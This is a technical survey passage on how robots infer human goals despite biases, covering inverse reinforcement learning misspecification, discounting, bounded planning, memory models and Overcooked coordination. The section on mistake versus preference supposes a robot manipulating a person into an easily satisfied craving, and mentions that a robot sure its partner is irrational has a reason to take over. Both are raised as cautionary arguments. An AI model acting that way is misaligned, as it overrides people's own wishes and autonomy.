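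For example, suppose people's hands land on average half a centimetre to the right of the spot they are aiming for, with normally distributed scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The robot doesn't know about this bias. The divergence is 0.125 and c is 1, so the squared error can be at most 0.25. The error itself can therefore be at most half a centimetre, which is exactly the error the robot makes.

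The second condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees the person move up could infer a value above 6 when the true value is below 4, or the reverse.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train a program to copy the players' recorded actions, and treated this program as the true human. They then mixed it in increasing proportions with a near-optimal player to make a series of human models. The closer a model was to the recorded players, the better it located the pad they were aiming for. This is encouraging,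 but the test had only one unknown number, and each model in the series moved straight towards the correct one, whereas a designer who improves a model of people in one respect may make it worse in another.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors leave the robot's conclusions intact even though the model is wrong. They assume a finite number of states and actions and unlimited data. For a robot that uses the noisily rational model, their results are as follows:

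| What the robot has wrong | Does it still learn the best policy? | Does it still rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of random errors, if the best action is still the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Which action is most likely, because the person prefers a worse one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person discounts later rewards | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
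| How actions change the world | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row also applies only if the person takes every action at least occasionally. A robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational has no such protection against any error.

A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the values the robot infers. If a person's true β is 0.1 and the robot assumes 0.05, the robot will estimate every difference in value to be twice as large as it is, but it will still rank the options correctly. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a wrong β made a robot arm too confident after a single reach, because that arm had seen only one action.

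Inferring the strength of a person's preferences from how often they pick each option requires a single β for all of their choices, but time pressure can easily change β. Suppose a relaxed person with a β of 0.1 chooses between two options 20 points apart in value, and later, in a hurry and with a β of 0.05, chooses between two others 30 points apart. They pick the better option 88% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. A robot that assumes a β of 0.1 throughout will infer differences of 20 and 15 points and wrongly conclude that the person cares more about the first choice.

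The third row covers systematic errors. If a person prefers the fast tower but usually builds the stable one because they overestimate the chance that the fast one will fall, the robot will infer that they want the stable tower, and more data will make the robot more certain of this.

The discount rate matters because a robot can add points to its inferred reward function that cancel out under the rate it assumes but not under the true one. Say the robot assumes that points lose 10% of their value with each step. It could add 9,000 points for picking up the red cup and subtract 10,000 at the next step. The subtraction is worth 9,000 points one step earlier, so the two changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. If points really lose only 9% per step, the subtraction is worth 9,100, and the inferred reward function wrongly penalises picking up the red cup by 100 points.

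Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that these errors can be large. A mistake about discounting or about how actions change the world, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They also proved that the noisily rational model cannot guarantee a good answer if the person's policy differs even slightly from the predicted one. For example, if a person takes the left cup 51% of the time, an error of two percentage points is enough to reverse the inferred preference. That may not matter if the person hardly cares which cup they get, but a person who cares a lot could also choose each cup about half the time when in a hurry.

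Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data single out one reward function, which is rarely true, and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Both objections are right, and Hong and colleagues mention both limitations. But Skalse and Abate's strongest results concern the worst case over a huge range of reward functions, including bizarre ones like the penalty for the red cup. A robot that only has to work out which of two towers its partner is building can go wrong in far fewer ways. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could help, as long as the true one is still included.

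Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference about a person's goals much more than the irrationality itself did, and that some biases even make behaviour more informative. For a robot's designer, knowing what kind of irrationality a person has may therefore matter more than knowing its details.

### Learning the biases from data

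A designer might have the robot learn a model of human biases instead of choosing one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to make some assumption, so they tested two. In the first version, the robot knew the person's rewards in some tasks, learned the planner from those tasks, and used it to infer the rewards in others. In the second, the robot assumed that people are close to noisily rational, so the network began as a noisily rational planner and then adjusted to fit the observed behaviour.

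They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximated planning, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Better networks might reduce this loss, but they would still need one of the two assumptions.

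More recent work gets the assumption from a language model. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues train AI systems on comparisons between pairs of answers, and a language model judges whether each preferred answer looks biased. If it does, the method lowers β for that comparison, which then counts for less. They tested this on simulated judgements in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The resulting system chose the unbiased answer on 67.6% of test questions, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed β, the figure was about 1.7%, whichever value they used. This fits Skalse and Abate's result, since a single β only changes the scale of the rewards and cannot correct for judgements that are mostly wrong.

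The method worked only where the language model could detect the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. So the improvement came from information about which answers are mistakes, and the comparisons did not contain it.

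### Mistake or preference

A robot that only needs to predict its partner's next action can ignore most of these difficulties. A partner who usually builds the stable tower will probably build it again, whether they dislike risk or overrate the chance that the fast tower will fall.

A robot meant to help its partner score better has to decide whether the partner's choices reflect a mistake or a dislike of risk. If the fast tower earns 4 points more on average and the partner avoids it by mistake, a robot that goes along with the choice loses them an average of 4 points each time. If the partner dislikes risk, going along with the choice is the right way to help. No record of the partner's tower choices can settle which explanation is right, because both fit it.

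Horter and colleagues hold that the robot should act on what people would choose without the bias. They assume that people have true preferences which their biases sometimes hide. They admit that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The reply is convincing for errors of logic, such as judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. It is weaker for risk aversion, because the experiments show that people avoid risk, but not that they would be better off taking it.

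The opposite position is that the robot should defer to what people actually choose. Armstrong and Mindermann give an argument for caution, since a robot that is sure its partner is irrational has a reason to take over. Even a little uncertainty about what the person wants can have this effect. Suppose a robot can leave someone alone, which is worth 100 points to them, or manipulate them into craving something that is easy to supply. By the person's original wishes, the manipulation is worth 60 points. But the robot assigns a 1% probability to the new craving being the person's real goal, in which case satisfying it would be worth 5,000. The manipulation then scores 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 60, or about 109, so the robot prefers it.

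However, in some circumstances people prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words rather than the literal instruction. Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth report this in a later summary of the research behind *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, their paper at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference. This supports looking past the literal instruction, but wanting a robot to understand a badly worded request is different from wanting it to overrule a cautious choice.

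A robot can also ask people what they want. *Distill* (2026) presents a system in which users list the steps of a task and then mark whether they care about each action itself or only its result. For example, a user who tells a hospital robot to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor can mark that the doctor only needs to end up with it. If the doctor is busy, the robot may then ask a nurse to hand it over. Asking still depends on the normative assumption that people's answers reflect what they want, but most people would accept that assumption more readily than a robot's guess about their biases. A partner stacking cups against the clock has no time to answer questions, so the robot would have to ask before the work starts.

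## Simulated people with known biases

To check whether a robot has inferred a person's goal correctly, a researcher has to know what the goal was. That is hard with real people, because the same biases may affect both what they do and what they say they want. *Human irrationality* adds that researchers cannot choose which biases a volunteer has. Many researchers therefore start with a simulated person, a program that pursues a known goal with a known bias. They run the robot's algorithm on the program's behavior and check whether it recovers the goal, the bias or both.

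A test like this can show that a method works if its assumptions hold, which is not guaranteed, because the calculation may take too long or two goals may lead to the same actions. But the researcher usually writes both the simulated person and the algorithm's model of that person, and the two are often nearly the same program. If the algorithm recovers the discount rate of a simulated hyperbolic discounter, that is no evidence that people discount hyperbolically. The researcher also tells the algorithm in advance which kinds of bias to consider, which avoids the limits on identifying goals that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

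### Temptation on the way to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated people who walk across a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that doughnut shop and reaches the café. Alice's route is odd for someone who wanted a doughnut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started.

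Alice and Beth both discount later rewards hyperbolically, so as they get near a doughnut, their desire for it grows relative to their desire for the café. Alice is naive, meaning she plans as if her present preferences will last, while Beth is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the change and plans around it.

Suppose, in a simplified version with one doughnut shop, that a doughnut is worth 10 points and a meal at the café is worth 18. A reward d minutes away keeps 1 / (1 + d) of its value.

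| | Doughnut | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.5 (3 minutes away) | 3.0 (5 minutes) | 2.6 (6 minutes) |
| After 2 minutes on the short route | 5.0 (1 minute) | 4.5 (3 minutes) | |

Alice sets off on the short route because 3.0 is the highest number in the first row, but two minutes later she prefers the doughnut. Beth knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, worth 2.5 to her now, so she takes the long route. Without a long route, she would go straight to the nearest doughnut shop, unless she valued the café enough to expect to resist the doughnut.

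In the full model, both women choose by the noisily rational formula, and the value of each step includes the value of the steps they expect to take later. When Alice predicts a choice three steps ahead, she applies the discount for a three-step delay. Beth uses a delay of zero, because the choice will be immediate when she makes it. Each restaurant also gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

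The algorithm is given only the route. It evaluates many possible people, each with a degree of liking for each restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), a discount rate and a β. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination, as it does for each goal in ordinary inverse planning.

Because the algorithm infers all these properties jointly, each conclusion depends on the others. Alice's route implies either that she chooses very randomly or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, or she would not have set out for the café, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts. If the noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed. The algorithm keeps both this explanation and the earlier one, and the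 higher the probability it assigns to her false belief, the more strongly it infers that she likes noodles.

In one case, the simulated person makes three trips, eats doughnuts on the first and third, and takes Beth's long route to the café on the second. Evans and colleagues report a probability of 0.59 under their model that this person prefers the café. Under a model that assumes fixed preferences, the person prefers doughnuts and the second trip is noise.

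Two doughnut trips out of three can still suggest that a person prefers the café, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person who prefers the café but gives in to temptation has a 50% chance of making each of the three trips as observed. The chance of all three is 0.5³, or 0.125. A person who prefers doughnuts has a 90% chance of each doughnut trip but only a 10% chance of the long detour, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person prefers the café is now 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.081), or 61%. If people who prefer doughnuts take the detour only 5% of the time, that probability rises to 76%. The full model also assigns a higher probability to the café preference as the researchers make very random behaviour less likely.

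Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges, reasoning that people are experienced at working out what others want in everyday situations. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, followed by Alice's or Beth's route, and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, 71 people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The three explanations people gave most often were also the model's three highest-ranked.

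The third experiment provides weaker evidence. Of the 50 people who saw the three trips, 27 (54%) thought that the person preferred the café, a split that chance would often produce. So the judges did not clearly favour the café, but they also did not simply assume that the most frequent choice was the preferred one. Like the ratings that Baker and colleagues collected, the judges' answers are evidence about how people explain behaviour and cannot show that anyone plans like Alice or Beth.

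A robot that recognises temptation could help a person resist it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) puts a simulated person like Alice in a self-driving car on a similar grid. The car proposes each move, and the person either accepts it or takes over, which takes some effort. The car is not told how steeply the person discounts future rewards or how much they mind taking over.

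At first the car tries the direct route, and the person takes over to stop for a doughnut. The car learns about the person from this, and on later trips it proposes a detour that takes two extra steps and avoids the shop. The person accepts the detour only if taking over requires moderate effort. If it requires very little, they override the car whenever they disagree and still get a doughnut. If it requires a lot, they don't take over even on the direct route. The simulated person also assumes that the car will do as they wish from the next step onwards, which makes them easier to influence than someone who has noticed what the car is doing.

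### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a wider range of biases in *Human irrationality*. They started from the standard calculation of the best plan, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and changed one part of it at a time.

| Simulated person | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
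| Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest result of an action as more certain than it is |
| Optimist or pessimist | Overrates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
| Loss-averse | Weighs losses more than gains, and counts each extra point for less |
| Peak-focused | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Steep discounter | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Short horizon | Ignores everything after a fixed number of steps |
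| Hyperbolic discounter | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

These simulated people acted in three environments. The first was a set of 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The second was a frozen lake of 25 squares, where people slip sideways a fifth of the time and lose 10 points if they fall into a hole. The third was a driving task in which a car merges into a lane between two others.

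These tests produced the earlier finding that some biases make behaviour more informative. In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. After 30 actions, the observer had learned the most from a strong optimist.

In one layout of the lake, a short-sighted person reveals more about their rewards than a rational one. A rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing, so watching them reveals nothing about the nearer reward. A person who looks only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth nothing, so watching one walk reveals its value.

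Random errors can help for a similar reason. A rational person takes the better of two cups every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 20. With a β of 0.1, a noisily rational person takes it 52% of the time when the difference is 1 point and 88% of the time when it is 20. An observer who knows β and sees enough choices can work out the size of the difference.

In the driving task, the simulated drivers had one of four possible reward functions, and the observer tried to work out which. The results below convert the scores that Chan and colleagues report into the probability that the observer typically gave to the right one:

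| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four possibilities, 25% is no better than guessing. The drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. Among those who looked less far ahead, the drivers who cared most about speed could be identified because they left the road to overtake.

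Human biases may not help a robot at the strength people actually have them. The researchers compared rational behaviour with the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work for a demonstration, but a partner trying to finish a tower has no reason to plan badly to help the robot.

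The benefit also disappears if the robot has the wrong model. When the robot assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could give the true reward a lower probability than it had before seeing anything. On the lake, a person who looks four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because the large one is beyond that range. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, and every further walk makes it more confident in this mistake.

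An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true when the robot confused the two kinds of short-sightedness in the table, the steep discount and the fixed horizon. This is the most useful result of the simulations for a designer, because psychologists are much surer of the direction of most biases than of their size. But here too, each simulated person had only one bias.

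### Limited planning

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, simulated people who act on incomplete plans, which is a less crude way to describe someone who has not thought everything through than a fixed horizon. Each time the simulated person plans, the program draws a random search budget, which is the maximum number of situations the person can consider. The person follows the resulting plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then plans again.

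In one of their tasks, a simulated person walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. On one walk, the person picks up a key, sets off, then turns back for a second. The algorithm first rates the yellow gem, which requires only one key, as the most likely goal, then switches to the blue gem when the person turns back. On another walk, the person uses their only key on the first door between them and the blue gem, without first collecting the two other keys they need. They can no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still infers that they wanted it. A robot partner that could infer goals this way might hand over a missing key before the person got stuck.

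The noisily rational model handles the first walk badly. It allows for random actions at every step, so it assigns a reasonable probability to the person undoing what they have just done, and it still rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal. In the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the randomness is in the planning. Once the simulated person has a plan, they carry it out, so turning back is strong evidence that the plan has changed.

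To infer a goal, their algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it extends the plans that have run out, raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the step and lowers the weight of the rest. Because it does not have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance, it was about eight times faster per step in the maze than the noisily rational method, even though the researchers gave that method the routes beforehand to save computation. A quarter of the way through a walk, the new algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the noisily rational method. By three quarters of the way, the older method was more accurate, at 80% against 74%.

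Eight people also watched ten of these walks, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the person wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's and at 0.51 with the noisily rational method's.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on routes from five real people, which is more relevant to robots than agreement with judges. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the maze, compared with 33% for guessing. In a second task, stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it did so in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. So the method can work on real people, though five are too few to say how well.

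*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends the approach to an open-ended set of words, for cases where the robot has no list of possible goals. The algorithm proposes words based on how the blocks are arranged. When someone has put an *i* on an *n*, for example, it proposes "pink" and checks whether the person's moves fit. This version also combines the two kinds of imperfection. The simulated person uses a limited search to estimate the value of each action, then makes a noisily rational choice governed by β.

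In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) tried to infer the search budget itself. They point out that the noisily rational model depends only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to work out. Suppose two arrangements of the cups allow equally good towers, but in the second arrangement the first move looks useless until the fifth. The noisily rational model predicts the same behaviour in both, although a person with a small budget will miss the tower in the second.

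The algorithm can infer the budget without running a separate simulation for every possible budget. A search that looks twenty steps ahead also produces the results for one step, two steps and so on along the way. The algorithm can save what the person would have done at each point, so a single search gives the predictions for all twenty budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated people in a maze, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the next moves exactly, compared with 20% for the noisily rational model. Fitting the noisily rational model gave about the same β for all five, so β did not reflect how far ahead each one looked.

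They then applied the method to records of real people. In one set, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other person will understand. The other set consists of chess games. Most of the advantage disappeared:

| Task | Inferred search budget | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people in a maze | 44% | 20% |
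| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The alternative in the first three rows is the noisily rational model. In chess it is another search model, which adjusts how much players rely on their first impression of a move. Part of the drop comes from differences between the tasks. In the colour game, even a model with no reasoning about the other player was right 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But the maze was also the only task in which the people searched exactly as modelled, so a designer who saw only the first row would expect far too much.

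The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. A robot could therefore represent time pressure as a smaller budget, assuming that a hurried partner searches less rather than chooses more randomly.

### People who forget

A person can also plan well from false beliefs about the situation. Someone who has forgotten where they left a cup may search the table in a sensible order and still look irrational to a robot that can see the cup. Zhu and colleagues modeled this with a simulated forgetful agent that goes back to check an object it has already seen, and used it to test whether an assistant can tell how forgetful someone is.

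The task takes place in a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in the hallway and can see only the squares right around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and there is another object at the end of each arm of the T. The person scores by going to the arm whose object matches the one in the room, and scores more for getting there quickly.

At every step, each stored sighting of the object turns into a blank with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of surviving three steps. A second sighting one step earlier raises the chance that at least one survives to about 32%. The simulated person infers what is probably true from the remaining memories and chooses an almost optimal action for that belief. Because an old memory can change at any step, the person must reprocess the whole remembered history each time instead of just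 adding the latest observation.

The person also plans with their own forgetfulness in mind. With a perfect memory, they look into the room once and go straight to the right arm. With θ at 0.4 they stay to look several times, and with θ at 0.7 they go back to check. With θ at 1 there is no point in looking, so they pick an arm at random.

An observer who wants to estimate θ cannot see what the person remembers, so it has to consider many possible memories for every possible θ. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which has two layers of guesses. The outer layer contains candidate values of θ. For each of these, the inner layer contains a sample of memories that a person with that θ might now have. After each action, the filter goes through these steps:

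1. It updates every sampled memory with what the person has just seen and randomly blanks parts of it, using the θ that the memory belongs to.
2. It works out what a person with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates how likely that person would be to take the action that the observer saw.
4. It raises the weight of the memories and the values of θ that made the action likely, and lowers the weight of the others.

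Suppose there are only two candidates, 0.1 and 0.7, and they are equally likely. The person is on the way to the arms and turns back towards the room. If 5% of the sampled memories for 0.1 lead to turning back, and 60% of those for 0.7 do, that one action raises the probability that 0.7 is correct from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%.

The researchers ran the filter on simulated people with θ set from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. After 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze, the average estimate was within 0.01 of the true value. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and most of that improvement came in the first two or three trips. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. When θ was 0.4, the filter's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6, because people with either level of memory often act the same way.

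These results are very good, but the conditions were very favourable. The observer was given the maze, the scoring and the exact way memories fade, and the true θ was always among its candidate values. The simulated memories simply turn blank at a constant rate, whereas real people also misremember, and remember some things better than others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

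They then built an assistant on top of the filter. It knows where the right arm is but not how forgetful the person is. At each step it can do nothing, remind the person of what they saw at a small cost, or tell them what to do at a higher cost. It learned by trial and error to choose according to its estimate of θ:

| Simulated person's θ | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely intervene |
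| 0.4 to 0.8 | Give many more reminders, and some direct advice |
| 0.9 or 1 | Rely mainly on direct advice |

The assistant also learned to time its reminders, usually giving them near the end of a trip, just before the person had to choose an arm. When θ is 0.9, a reminder has only a 10% chance of lasting a single step, so direct advice is worth the larger penalty. An assistant that represented forgetfulness as a low β would have no reason to choose a reminder over advice, because the noisily rational model has no memory for a reminder to restore.

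### Letting β vary

Building a model of planning or memory for each new task takes a lot of work. It is easier to keep the noisily rational formula and let β change. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a model of how people give feedback to a machine should be personal, contextual and dynamic. Novices and experts differ in which situations they can judge reliably, a doctor may check a machine's output more carefully than someone using a phone, and people's energy and knowledge change as they work. They present these as research questions and do not test a model.

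They are also critical of simulated people. They examine a standard set of tests in which simulated users make systematic mistakes, skip difficult comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. They welcome the tests as a step towards realism but object that none of these errors comes from research on cognitive biases or from human data. This criticism applies less to Evans and colleagues, who took their discounting curve from psychology, than to the simulated memories that go blank at a constant rate.

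Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes giving each state its own β. A person might choose carefully at most of the table and carelessly near the moving arm. The probability of a whole path is then

P(path) ∝ exp(sum of β(s) × r(s) over the states s on the path)

where r(s) is the reward in state s. The difficulty is that only the product of β and r affects the prediction. A single wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, but wrong values for separate states can also change their order. Lerner's answer is to watch several people and assume that they all want the same thing, so that any differences between them must come from β. That does not help if everyone becomes careless in the same place. The evidence so far is one small grid example in which the method recovered the numbers that Lerner had put in, and Lerner states that the planned experiments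 did not produce results.

The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which lowers β for judgements that a language model considers biased, gives every single judgement its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (t − D)))

D is the language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, t is a threshold, and m sets how sharply β changes around it. In the larger of two experiments, t was 0.4 and m was 30. With these settings, a judgement with D at 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, one at 0.4 gets 0.5, and one at 0.6 gets 0.002. Judgements with D well above the threshold therefore have almost no influence.

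Horter and colleagues simulated the judgements using questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases, pairing an unbiased answer with a biased one. The questions came in two sets, one of 205 and one of about 29,000. The 67.6% of unbiased answers reported earlier comes from the larger set, with three biased judgements to each unbiased one. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased judgements, the figure was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. With five biased judgements to each unbiased one, it was 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for a fixed β.

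On the smaller set, making β depend only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the judge had chosen, produced 9.4% unbiased answers. This was about the same as with a fixed β, while a β based on the chosen answer produced 54.6%. The result counts against adjusting β by context alone, at least for systematic errors.

The arithmetic of training explains why. Each judgement pushes the score of the preferred answer up relative to the other one, and the strength of the push is

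β × (1 − the probability that the model currently gives to that choice)

This number can shrink to zero, but it can never become negative. At the start, when both answers have the same score, the probability is one half. Three biased judgements and one unbiased one then push as follows:

| β, biased judgements | β, unbiased judgement | Push towards the biased answer | Push towards the unbiased answer |
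|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

Lowering β for all four judgements, as in the second row, leaves the biased answer three times as strong as the right one. Lowering it for only the three biased judgements helps, but the right answer becomes the stronger one only when each of them counts for less than a third as much as the unbiased one. Even in the last row, the right answer comes entirely from the unbiased judgement, and the low β only keeps the others from outweighing it.

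At the cup table, the robot may have no unbiased choices to learn from. If a partner overrates the chance that the fast tower will fall, the error affects every choice between the two towers. A robot that lowered β for all of these choices would learn almost nothing about what the partner wants. It could still learn from them if it modeled how much the partner overrates the risk, just as two trips to the doughnut shop can be compatible with preferring the café.

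## Cooperative computer games

In a cooperative computer game, a program can play with a real person instead of a simulated one, and the scoring rules still set the goal. A few minutes of play also produce hundreds of decisions, each depending on the ones before it.

### Overcooked

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At every step each cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with the object in front of them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this version to make coordination hard. They designed five kitchens:

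| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily block each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's side of the kitchen suits a different job |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks collide unless they go round in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter beats carrying them round, but few people see this at once |

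The kitchens test how well two players stay out of each other's way and divide the work. A computer can play thousands of games in them. Other researchers soon adopted them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing groups of programs, includes all five kitchens, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the recordings of human play that Carroll and colleagues made in 2019.

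### Training with copies and training with a human model

By 2019, programs had beaten experts at Go and StarCraft after training largely in self-play, or with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play works there because the games are competitive. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the program. For example, a move that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply may earn it 7 if a human opponent replies badly. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake lowers the score for both players. The program may pick a move worth 8 points if its partner makes the matching move, but the team gets 1 if the partner makes a different one.

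The partner doesn't even have to make a mistake. In Coordination Ring, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works. An agent (a program that plays the game) that has trained only with copies of itself may settle on one direction and never meet the other. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures the damage by pairing agents that learned by the same method from different random starting points:

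| Kitchen | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model of human play would help. They recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen, with each game lasting about three minutes, and split the recordings in half. They used one half to train a human model by behaviour cloning, so that it copied what people had done in similar situations. They used the other half to train a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person during tests. An agent then learned by trial and error to score well alongside the human model.

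The self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy. In most kitchens, it came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself, which is about the highest score possible with that partner.

The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Those who played with the model-trained agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens. In the other two, they scored about the same as those who played with the better of the two rival agents. Overall, they scored significantly higher than people who played with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or with an agent from a small population that had trained together (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person and the model-trained agent outscored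 two people playing together.

That result leaves out 41 games, including some in which people deliberately got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). People do test unfamiliar machines, so robot designers should arguably expect this behavior.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept walking into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often took whichever direction the person left free.

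A human model can also do harm if a program treats its predictions as certain. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that used a model to predict its partner's actions and searched ahead for its own best move. It did well with an exact model of the proxy. With a model cloned from the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing. The planner assumed its partner had no randomness, so a small error in the model could repeat until the end of the game.

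### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Behaviour cloning needs recordings from the same kitchen where the agent will work. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, looked for a human model that needs no recordings but can still handle systematic errors.

Laidlaw and Dragan begin with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the person's goal is simply to reach the office, the noisily rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as it did on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent and the repeated error as coincidence. Laidlaw and Dragan show that, in general, once the rewards are known, the model's prediction depends only on the current state and not on the person's earlier actions.

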